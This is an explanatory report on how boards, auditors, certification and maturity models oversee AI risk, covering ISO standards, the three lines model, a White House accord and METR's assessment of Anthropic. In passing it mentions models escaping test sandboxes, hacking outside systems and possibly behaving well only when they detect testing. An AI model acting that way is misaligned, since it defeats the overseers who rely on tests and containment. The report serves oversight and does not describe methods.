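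Luttenton and colleagues also describe a retail brokerage whose operational losses fell sharply after its chief risk officer set up a disciplined process for recording them. This is one company's account, without published figures, but it fits the refund example. ERM seems most likely to help with losses that happen often enough to be counted.

### What the method assumes

The rating of mistaken refunds relied on three assumptions, which also underlie most ERM practice. Sudden gains in AI capability could undermine each of them.

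- **Someone can estimate the likelihood.** The example company had 4,000 rechecked refunds to work from. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, especially when the consequences are severe, and recommends a combination of techniques.
- **The risk changes slowly compared with the reviews.** The second rating used three months of data from an agent that stayed the same, and the company expected the rating to hold until the next quarter.
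- **Harm matters through its effect on the company's own objectives.** ISO asks companies to consider their obligations and the views of other people when they set their criteria. Harm to an outsider affects the rating only if the company has included it in those objectives or criteria.

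## How the board oversees AI risk

A company can use a heat map to decide which risks to send to the board, but directors still have to know what to do with them. Most directors work part-time. The example company's board meets once a quarter, so it can't approve every refund or test every model. It has to make the few decisions that managers can't make for it, then check whether anyone is carrying them out.

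### What directors decide and what they delegate

The board must set the risk appetite before managers can make most other decisions about risk. For example, it must decide whether the company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the code agent lets through a $200 million theft. If the board says no, managers must add a control, such as requiring an engineer to sign every change to code that moves money, or take the agent off payment code. Managers can decide smaller matters without the board, such as whether the daily refund cap should be $60,000 or $20,000.

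Directors also decide who can stop an agent. They won't be available when forty suspicious refunds go out at two in the morning, so they have to delegate that authority in advance. The example company's board might let any supervisor on duty stop an agent but require the head of operations to approve the restart. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary stop causes a few hours of backlog and a mistaken restart could do far more damage. The board keeps the power to overrule managers who want to keep a profitable agent running.

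Suppose a tested fallback model and regular manual code review would cost $250,000 a year. The expected loss from the theft is only $20,000 a year, so a manager who has to justify spending by expected savings would probably never ask for the budget. Directors can still approve the spending because they are responsible for the company's survival.

Almost everything else belongs to managers. They choose the controls, test new models, set limits within the appetite and report the results.

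ISO/IEC 38507, published in April 2022, is the international guidance on the board's role in overseeing AI. It builds on an older standard for governing information technology, under which the board evaluates how the company uses technology, directs managers through policies and monitors the results. Under ISO/IEC 38507, the board stays accountable for decisions that managers hand to an AI system. The guidance lists three ways in which AI differs from other software: it automates decisions, it works from data instead of rules that people wrote, and it can change over time. The last difference matters most here because an AI agent may change noticeably within months of the board approving it.

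The guidance came out seven months before ChatGPT. It sets no level of acceptable risk, and companies can't certify against it. It is most useful as an agenda for a board that has never discussed AI, since it covers decision-making, data, culture, compliance and risk appetite in turn.

### The legal minimum

Directors in the United States also have a legal duty of oversight. This duty comes mainly from the law of Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly made illegal payments for patient referrals, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about legal compliance. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they set up no such system or consciously ignore its warnings, but not if they make an honest misjudgement.

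Shareholders rarely won these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food.

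Delaware's courts have generally left ordinary business risk to directors, even when directors handle it badly, so a company whose business depends on AI will not necessarily face the same claim if its board does not oversee AI. After Russian hackers got into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity once in about two years. The court dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the company was the victim of a crime and had not broken a law itself.

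The example company's directors might be liable for some losses but not others. The law requires payments firms to check for money laundering. If the code agent approved a change that switched off those checks, and the board had never asked how anyone supervised the agent, shareholders might have a case like the one against Blue Bell. A $200 million theft would do the company more harm, but it looks more like SolarWinds, so the directors would probably owe nothing. A board that does only what the law requires could therefore miss the risk most likely to destroy the company.

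Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, expects that directors will be held to a higher standard. Boards have always depended on managers for information, but AI tools could let directors analyse the company themselves. If a tool could reasonably have spotted a risk, directors may find it harder to excuse having missed it. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software and training to boards. Delaware's test is based on good faith, so directors who only failed to use a better tool face little risk of liability under it for now. Investors and regulators could adopt a higher standard sooner than the courts.

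### The three lines model

To get reliable information, a board needs sources with different incentives to tell the truth. The usual way to arrange this is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains and revised in 2020. The first line is the staff who provide a product or service and manage its risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

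At the example company, the heads of service and engineering run the agents, so they own the risks. A risk manager questions their ratings and would object if the head of engineering lowered a risk's likelihood rating without changing any code. An internal auditor then tests whether the system works. Suppose the risk manager reports that mistaken refunds cost about $900 a month, well within the $2,000 limit, but the auditor finds that staff recheck only refunds made during office hours, while most fraud attempts come at night. Both reports are honest, but the board would have drawn the wrong conclusion if it had seen only the risk manager's report.

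The model assumes that people have time to check each other's work. Serine (2026), a compliance specialist at KLA Digital, argues that the model still holds for AI agents but comes under strain when they act inside business processes. A policy for the service agent is of limited use if no one can intervene while the agent is issuing refunds or reconstruct afterwards why it issued them. At the example company, the risk manager probably needs the power to stop the agent and live access to the refund logs rather than a quarterly summary.

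### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*. Research and product teams would be the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett argued that this structure could expose risks that no team covers and help the board oversee managers.

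In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found no public sign that the leading developers had internal auditors, a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or the three lines model, which most listed companies have. This finding dates from 2024, and Schuett acknowledges that developers may have had structures they did not publicise.

Much of the argument concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer may never run a relevant test, or the results may not hold in real use. The people who test a model during training often also built it and want to release it. Tests usually show what a model does but not why, which would be a serious weakness if a model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. Internal auditors could ask how the company chose its tests and sit in when staff interpret the results. They could also check whether the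 developer keeps its own safety promises, some of which oblige it to pause work at great expense.

The other two benefits Schuett describes depend on the auditors' independence from managers. The first is that the board is better informed. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Most of those directors left after staff protested, and he returned. Schuett says this shows how much can depend on what a board knows, but doesn't claim that auditors would have prevented any of it. The second benefit is that whistleblowers have a safe contact. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could go to the auditors without publicly bypassing a manager or leaking sensitive details.

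An internal audit that found flaws in a developer's risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months, though Schuett thinks this would often be in the developer's own interest. Managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. And few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so a new team might follow all the right procedures and still miss problems. This shortage of expertise seems the most serious difficulty. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but those auditors were checking things the profession already understood, such as accounts and access rights.

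The proposal is still sensible because much of the work needs no deep knowledge of AI. An auditor can check whether a test required by policy took place, and whether the person who approved the result had a bonus that depended on the release. Schuett left open how a developer should organise the function day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) has since addressed that question.

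### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology leaders promised to build something very similar when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The six were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). In the accord, as in NIST's recent titles, "super intelligence" means AI in general. The one-page text followed a summer in which three of the six companies disclosed that their models had gone beyond test environments.

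The Accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of its "four layers of controls and audits":

- Robust internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
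- An empowered internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

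The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that their companies are committed to the steps regardless. The Accord names no enforcer and sets no penalty. According to Mascellino, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

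Its layers resemble the three lines model, but they don't match it exactly.

| Layer of the Accord | Closest part of the three lines model | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | The Accord has no separate risk staff to challenge the people who build models |
| Internal checking team | Internal audit | The Accord doesn't require the team to be independent of management |
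| External auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance, which supplements the three lines | An "evaluator" might test a model without examining the company |
| Independent board committee | The board | The Accord gives the work to a committee, not to the whole board |

The internal checking team is the weakest fit. It sends its reports to the board committee, as an internal auditor would, but a company could still let the head of research choose the team's members and set their pay. The team must also make sure that problems get fixed, and if it fixes them itself, it will later have to audit its own work. Outside auditing is just as open to interpretation. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would give auditors deep access to non-public information and include systems that a developer uses only internally, but the Accord sets no terms for either.

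The pact's supporters present it as a way to earn trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that Amodei said the companies could "win safely". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

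A better argument for the Accord than these is that six companies have now named the same four things, and anyone can ask whether they exist. Before September, a developer could answer a shareholder's or customer's question about its internal auditors by saying that each company organises itself differently. A developer that falsely told investors or customers that it had the four things might break existing laws on misleading statements. Reports sent directly to directors could also be valuable. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings never reached the board, a committee of the kind the Accord describes might have heard them.

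Critics doubt that such promises survive commercial pressure. Before the Accord, Hatheway argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that self-regulation fails when a company's incentives and public safety diverge, and called for independent testing. Schuett supports internal audit but doesn't want to rely on developers to adopt it voluntarily, since they should not "grade their own homework". The Accord may not change much inside the companies either. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already had several of these practices, and that the practices had sometimes failed, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

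Under the Accord, a company that never appoints an auditor faces only embarrassment. A stronger version of self-regulation was already under discussion. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the standards body Demis Hassabis proposed in July would follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds the Authority, but a government agency supervises it. The Authority can fine or expel firms.

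The promise also depends on people who may leave. By mid-November Huang had resigned and Nvidia was looking for a new chief executive, according to headlines on Fortune's *Corporate Governance* page. The text commits the companies as well as their leaders, so the promise still applies to his successor, but the moral obligation is probably weaker for someone who didn't make the promise. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, are not among the six.

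On balance, the critics are right that the Accord can't make a reluctant company act. For now, it is useful because it gives outsiders questions to ask. The example company could ask its developer who leads the internal checking team, who can dismiss that person, which outside auditor the developer has appointed, and which directors read the reports. If the developer can't answer, that is also useful for its customers to know.

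### Which directors should do the work

The Accord calls for an independent committee but doesn't specify whether it must deal only with AI. Companies have three main options, and the simplest is for the full board to oversee AI risk. This makes sense because AI affects strategy, staffing and competition as well as safety, and every director shares the legal duty of oversight. But a full board has little time, and a quarterly agenda item won't let it examine problems such as how an agent splits refunds in much detail.

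An audit or risk committee can go into more detail. It already hears from internal auditors, and the New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees of listed companies to discuss how managers assess and handle risk. But many of its members will be accountants or former finance directors, and its agenda is usually full. It is also likely to treat AI as a controls problem. That approach suits risks such as mistaken refunds better than the risk that customers' AI agents will switch to a cheaper processor.

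A dedicated AI committee has more time for the subject and can recruit members who know it. Such a committee makes sense for an AI developer, because its main product is also its main risk. At other companies, the committee may struggle to find qualified members, and other directors may decide that AI is no longer their concern. The committee may also fail to pass information to the full board. In the SolarWinds case, shareholders alleged that a board committee had received a cybersecurity briefing and never reported it to the full board.

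The example company is small enough that its audit and risk committee can oversee AI risk, with one member who understands AI agents. The full board should keep three matters for itself: risk appetite, dependence on a single AI developer, and any loss the company might not survive. The committee's chair should report to the other directors after every meeting. If half the company's revenue came to depend on agents, a separate committee would be easier to justify.

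### What a useful board report contains

Many boards would receive a single line about the example company's agents, such as "AI risk: amber, stable", which is too little for directors to act on. A one-page report could give them enough information to make a decision.

| Item | Entry for this quarter |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Approve $250,000 a year for a tested fallback and manual code review, or accept the two risks marked below |
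| Mistaken refunds | About $900 a month, against a limit of $2,000. The figure comes from 3,000 rechecked refunds and applies only to the current model |
| Largest credible loss (marked) | A $200 million theft through a flaw that the code agent approves. The company has $30 million in cash and insurance. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year rests on judgement, with no track record behind it |
| Dependence (marked) | Both agents use one model. The service agent's fallback passed its test 12 days ago; the code agent has none |
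| Changes outside the company | The developer has released a stronger model. The company hasn't adopted it, but criminals may have |
| Incidents and near misses | A supervisor stopped the service agent once, for 40 minutes. It was a false alarm, and managers thanked her |
| Last shutdown drill | Six minutes from alarm to full stop; the target is five |
| Internal auditor's comment | Staff recheck only daytime refunds, so the true error rate may be higher |

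The report opens with the decision because directors read differently when they know they will have to vote. It gives the evidence behind each figure so that directors can see that the theft figure is a guess and the refund figure was measured. It also compares the possible loss from theft with what the company could pay, which a score of 5 on a heat map would not show. The near miss is important evidence that supervisors are willing to use their authority to stop the agent. If a year passed without a stop, the board should ask whether the agent had never needed stopping or people had been afraid to stop it.

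The auditor should write the last entry and send it directly to the committee. If the head of operations could edit it, the board would lose its independent check.

Schuett warns of a different problem, "assurance fatigue", which occurs when a board gets separate reports from compliance staff, auditors and outside testers who use different terms and scales. More checking can then leave directors less sure of the company's risks. A one-page summary with one set of terms helps, but someone has to get the auditors and the risk manager to agree on what counts as a mistaken refund.

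A quarterly report can still arrive too late, so the example company's chair should hear within a day if an agent causes a loss above $100,000, if the developer or a government withdraws the model, or if anyone overrides a supervisor's decision to stop.

### How far boards have got

*AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026) describes an IBM-commissioned survey of 3,221 executives between 14 and 24 September 2026. The executives worked for companies with at least 1,000 employees in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM sells software and consulting for AI governance, so it benefits if companies think their own governance is inadequate.

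Gibson (2026), in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, reports that 98% of the executives had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a dedicated AI committee on the board. The 98% is weak evidence of oversight, because a company can assign responsibility with one sentence in a committee's terms of reference. When IBM asked who answers for harm caused by an AI agent, the most common choice was the head of information or technology, at only 17%. In Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, lawyers at Alston & Bird argue that most companies lack both governance structures for AI and directors who understand it.

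In an IBM survey, 80% of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. IBM counted agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions and security breaches as incidents. Only 40% of the organisations with such an incident, or about a third of the whole sample, changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. This may often be a failure to keep up, as IBM presents it, but not every incident calls for a new policy. If the example company's agent refunded the wrong customer because of a software fault, an engineer could fix the fault without changing the policy. The 80% figure also combines boards with top executives, so it doesn't show how often incidents reached directors.

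Some 35% of respondents already run AI agents in production, and three-quarters expect agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027, but only 37% said their governance was designed to scale with agents. When AI moves faster than governance, 56% press ahead within agreed risk limits and a third wait. Pressing ahead is reasonable if the limits are well founded, but many may have little basis, because only 37% of respondents have a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost.

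Suppliers get even less attention. More than half of the executives admitted gaps in their governance of AI used by vendors and partners, and 21% monitor that risk continuously. Only 13% require independent assurance or certification.

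## Who checks the controls, and against what

Few firms in IBM's survey require independent assurance from their suppliers. If the example company asks its AI developer for it, the developer could send a certificate for its management system, an accountant's report on whether its controls worked, or outside experts' findings about its models. People call all of these audits, but they assess different things, and a developer could do well on one and badly on another at the same time.

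### Certification, attestation and evaluation

| | Certification | Attestation | Technical evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker examines | How an organisation runs a process | Whether particular controls worked over a period | What a model can do, how it behaves, or how fast models are improving |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews, samples of records | Samples of records from the whole period | Test results, internal data, interviews with researchers |
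| Yardstick | A published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Published criteria and the company's description of its controls | Usually the evaluator's own method |
| What a good result means | The process met the standard when the auditors looked | The controls worked, apart from any listed exceptions | The evaluator found no serious problem with the access and time available |

The usual attestation for software companies is a SOC 2 report, which accountants write under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. (CMMI appraisals are another kind of check, which ends in a maturity rating.)

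Suppose the example company tells its bank that staff recheck some refunds every day. A certification auditor would look for a written procedure, a person responsible for it and some recent records. An accountant preparing a Type 2 report covering 180 days might ask for the records from 25 of those days. If staff had skipped the check on nine days, the sample would miss all nine about a quarter of the time. A technical evaluator might ignore the records and try to persuade the agent to issue a false refund.

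Attestation also covers a period that has already ended. A report on January to June might reach the bank in August, and if the company moved its agent to a new model in July, the bank would be reading about the old one. Technical evaluation can be more current, but a failed attack proves less than a successful one, because another tester with a better idea or more time might have got through.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

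ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, usually a commercial audit firm. A national accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work. Firms can also sell certificates without being accredited, so a customer should look up who accredited the issuer.

All accredited bodies that certify management systems follow a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for auditors. An auditor with twenty years' experience in food factories can probably tell whether a company corrects its failures, but may not see why 300 failed attacks on last year's model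 are weak evidence about this year's.

Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess audit firms. It came out nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the firms that issued the earliest certificates had no finished international standard for what their auditors should know about AI. More firms are still entering the market. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that one accounting firm gained accreditation in July.

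Certification follows a three-year cycle:

1. **Stage 1.** Auditors read the main documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit.
2. **Stage 2.** They interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. It must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
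3. **Surveillance.** Auditors return at least once a year to check part of the system, including internal audits, management reviews and complaints.
4. **Recertification.** They audit the whole system again before the certificate expires.

A new model can go unexamined for most of a year between auditors' routine visits, just as it can between a company's own annual reviews. The company must tell its certification body about major changes to the management system, and the auditors can then make an extra visit. But the company could argue that replacing the model did not change the management system.

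The certificate includes a scope statement, usually a sentence or two on the activities, products and sites it covers. For an AI developer, it matters whether the scope includes developing models or only providing a service.

### Which frontier developers hold certificates

Amazon's cloud business announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other developers, the Q Business assistant, and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. Microsoft announced a certificate in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. The scopes may have grown since, but both certificates initially covered products on sale. If the example company used another developer's model through Bedrock, Amazon's certificate would cover how Amazon manages the service, but not how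 the other developer trained the model.

In January 2025, Anthropic announced a certificate for its "AI management system", a broader description than a list of products. A customer would need the scope statement to find out whether it covers training and the models that only Anthropic's staff use. That matters because the first of Anthropic's sandbox incidents took place during internal testing in April 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to find and correct failures, and Anthropic did later review its test runs, so the incident doesn't show that the auditors were wrong to certify it. But a customer would have been wrong to read the certificate as a promise that the sandboxes were secure.

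### The Accord's missing audit rules

One of the Accord's four layers is a check by an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord does not specify an auditing standard, professional qualification or test of independence, so a developer could keep its promise by hiring either an accountant to check its paperwork or a laboratory to attack its models.

In November, Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, described in *Schellman CEO* (2026) an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system, and the evaluator may have helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN made the same complaint that month in Federal News Network's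 *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and added that without a credible audit market, firms that do the work properly lose business to firms that don't.

Schellman and A-LIGN both sell AI audits, and Schellman issued the Amazon and Anthropic certificates. Their complaint is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the Accord. Their financial interest matters more for the remedy, because rules modelled on accounting would suit accredited firms like theirs and could exclude small research groups that know far more about frontier models. Desai partly concedes this, saying that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

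One new product combines the two kinds of expertise. Desai writes that the AICPA and the company behind AIUC-1 now offer a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. AIUC-1 is the protocol from which Pearlson adapted her risk categories. The product could suit the example company well, although the company's AI developer can release several models in a quarter.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six signatories will hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable, they will choose their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls. The contracts they sign in December may therefore determine much of what the auditors can examine.

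State laws face the same shortage of qualified people. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms. But financial auditors have licences and long-established accounting rules to check against. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist.

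Without shared rules, each developer decides what independence means. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. This income may be too small a part of Accenture's business to count as dependence, but the Accord provides no way to decide.

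The best evidence that such rules matter comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Under the Accord, developers can choose and pay their auditors, much as factories in Gujarat normally do.

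### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the most revealing example so far of what a technical evaluator can learn inside a developer and how little it may be able to publish. METR, a nonprofit, wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from AI helping with the research.

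METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not test those models itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says METR neither requested nor received access to them.

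METR's main public measure was an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's analytical choices, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities.

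After weighing all the evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The finding applies to "well-specified tasks", which have answers that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's statement that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

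METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work, but METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run to finish.

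Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason and probably one that many people worried about AI risk would accept. As a result, outsiders can see benchmark results compatible with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and have to trust METR that the hidden evidence points to about 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

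Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was about AI agents misbehaving inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the report left out nothing important to its conclusions. Details of how to make research faster are worth more to a competitor than details of agent misbehavior, so developers may redact most heavily on the questions where outsiders most need evidence.

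METR's independence was also good but not complete. It took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also depended on Anthropic for access, and acknowledged that it could lose that access in future if it criticised redactions.

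METR has nevertheless published conclusions critical of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

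METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A certification auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote and approved its risk report on time, but only people who understood the research and had read both versions could see that "about two" would have told the public more.

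Anthropic announced wider access for METR on 15 October, while the assessment was still under way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without seeing the evidence behind it. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

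### What certification to older standards changed

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, but researchers have examined older standards built on the same cycle of planning, checking and correcting. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and their sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more. They were also more likely to report no injuries, but the study found no clear change in the cost of injuries.

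Results for the environmental standard, ISO 14001, are more mixed. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) compared more than 3,000 US facilities subject to clean air law and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. They adjusted for each facility's record of pollution and compliance, and for the chance that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. Olivier Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the conformity was ceremonial, with documents that satisfied auditors but had little to do with daily work. These findings could both be right, because certified facilities could improve on average even if little changed at many of them.

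The closest comparison to AI safety may be OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing health and safety at work. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel (2024) found that it attracted workplaces that were already safer, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. A customer who only compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones would therefore have overestimated the standard's effect.

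On balance, certification seems to do more than improve appearances, at least for harms that a company can count. ERM also seems most likely to help with those harms. A factory that has injuries every month can see whether a new procedure helps, and so can its auditors. The example company could not learn that way whether its controls work against the $200 million theft, because it would probably go for years without one whether its controls were good or bad.

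## How maturity models score a company

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company passed its audit, but not how easily. A maturity model rates the company on a scale of levels, so managers can see which practices are weak and compare this year with last. Most AI maturity models take their levels from CMMI.

### CMMI's five levels

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense often received software late, over budget and full of faults. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers looked for a way to tell in advance which suppliers could deliver. They reasoned that a supplier's working habits would predict its results better than the promises in its bid. The institute released its first Capability Maturity Model in the early 1990s and later combined it with related models into CMMI. Many US government contracts still require a CMMI rating.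 The CMMI Institute now runs the model and is part of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk specialists.

Each level builds on the one below. The example company might test a new version of its AI model in any of these ways:

| Level | How the example company tests a new model |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | An engineer tries whatever occurs to her that day |
| 2. Managed | Each team plans its own tests and checks that someone has run them |
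| 3. Defined | Both teams adapt one company-wide test procedure to their own agent |
| 4. Quantitatively managed | The company knows the usual range of test results and investigates anything outside it |
| 5. Optimising | The company uses those figures to improve the procedure, then checks that the change worked |

IEEE's *Capability maturity model* explains that projects at level 1 succeed through "individual heroics". A company at this level loses its ability to test a model if the engineer who does the testing leaves.

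CMMI divides a company's work into 31 practice areas, such as planning, supplier agreements and handling incidents. According to CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026), the model describes what a company should do, and the company chooses how to do it. Level 2 used to concentrate on managing projects, but according to The Process Group's *Changes in CMMI V3*, it has included every practice area since version 3. So two companies rated at level 2 under different versions may have met quite different requirements.

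A company can begin with an evaluation appraisal, which CMMI Institute describes as a flexible way to find weaknesses. To get an official rating, it needs a benchmark appraisal, in which a licensed appraiser leads a team that examines records and interviews staff. The rating is valid for three years, according to CIO Wiki's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI)*. AI can change a lot in that time. A company rated in December 2023, when the best public systems were chatbots, could have displayed its rating until this month.

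### Whether higher levels produce better software

The CMMI Institute advertises 30% fewer defects, 47% less variation in cost and 43% less deviation in delivery time. Its *CMMI Technical Report* (2025), which covers more than 17,000 appraised units, reports that companies achieved 87% of their goals. ISACA's *Four New CMMI Adoption Pieces Available for Community* reports an 84% achievement rate for more than 33,000 objectives from 2019 to 2022.

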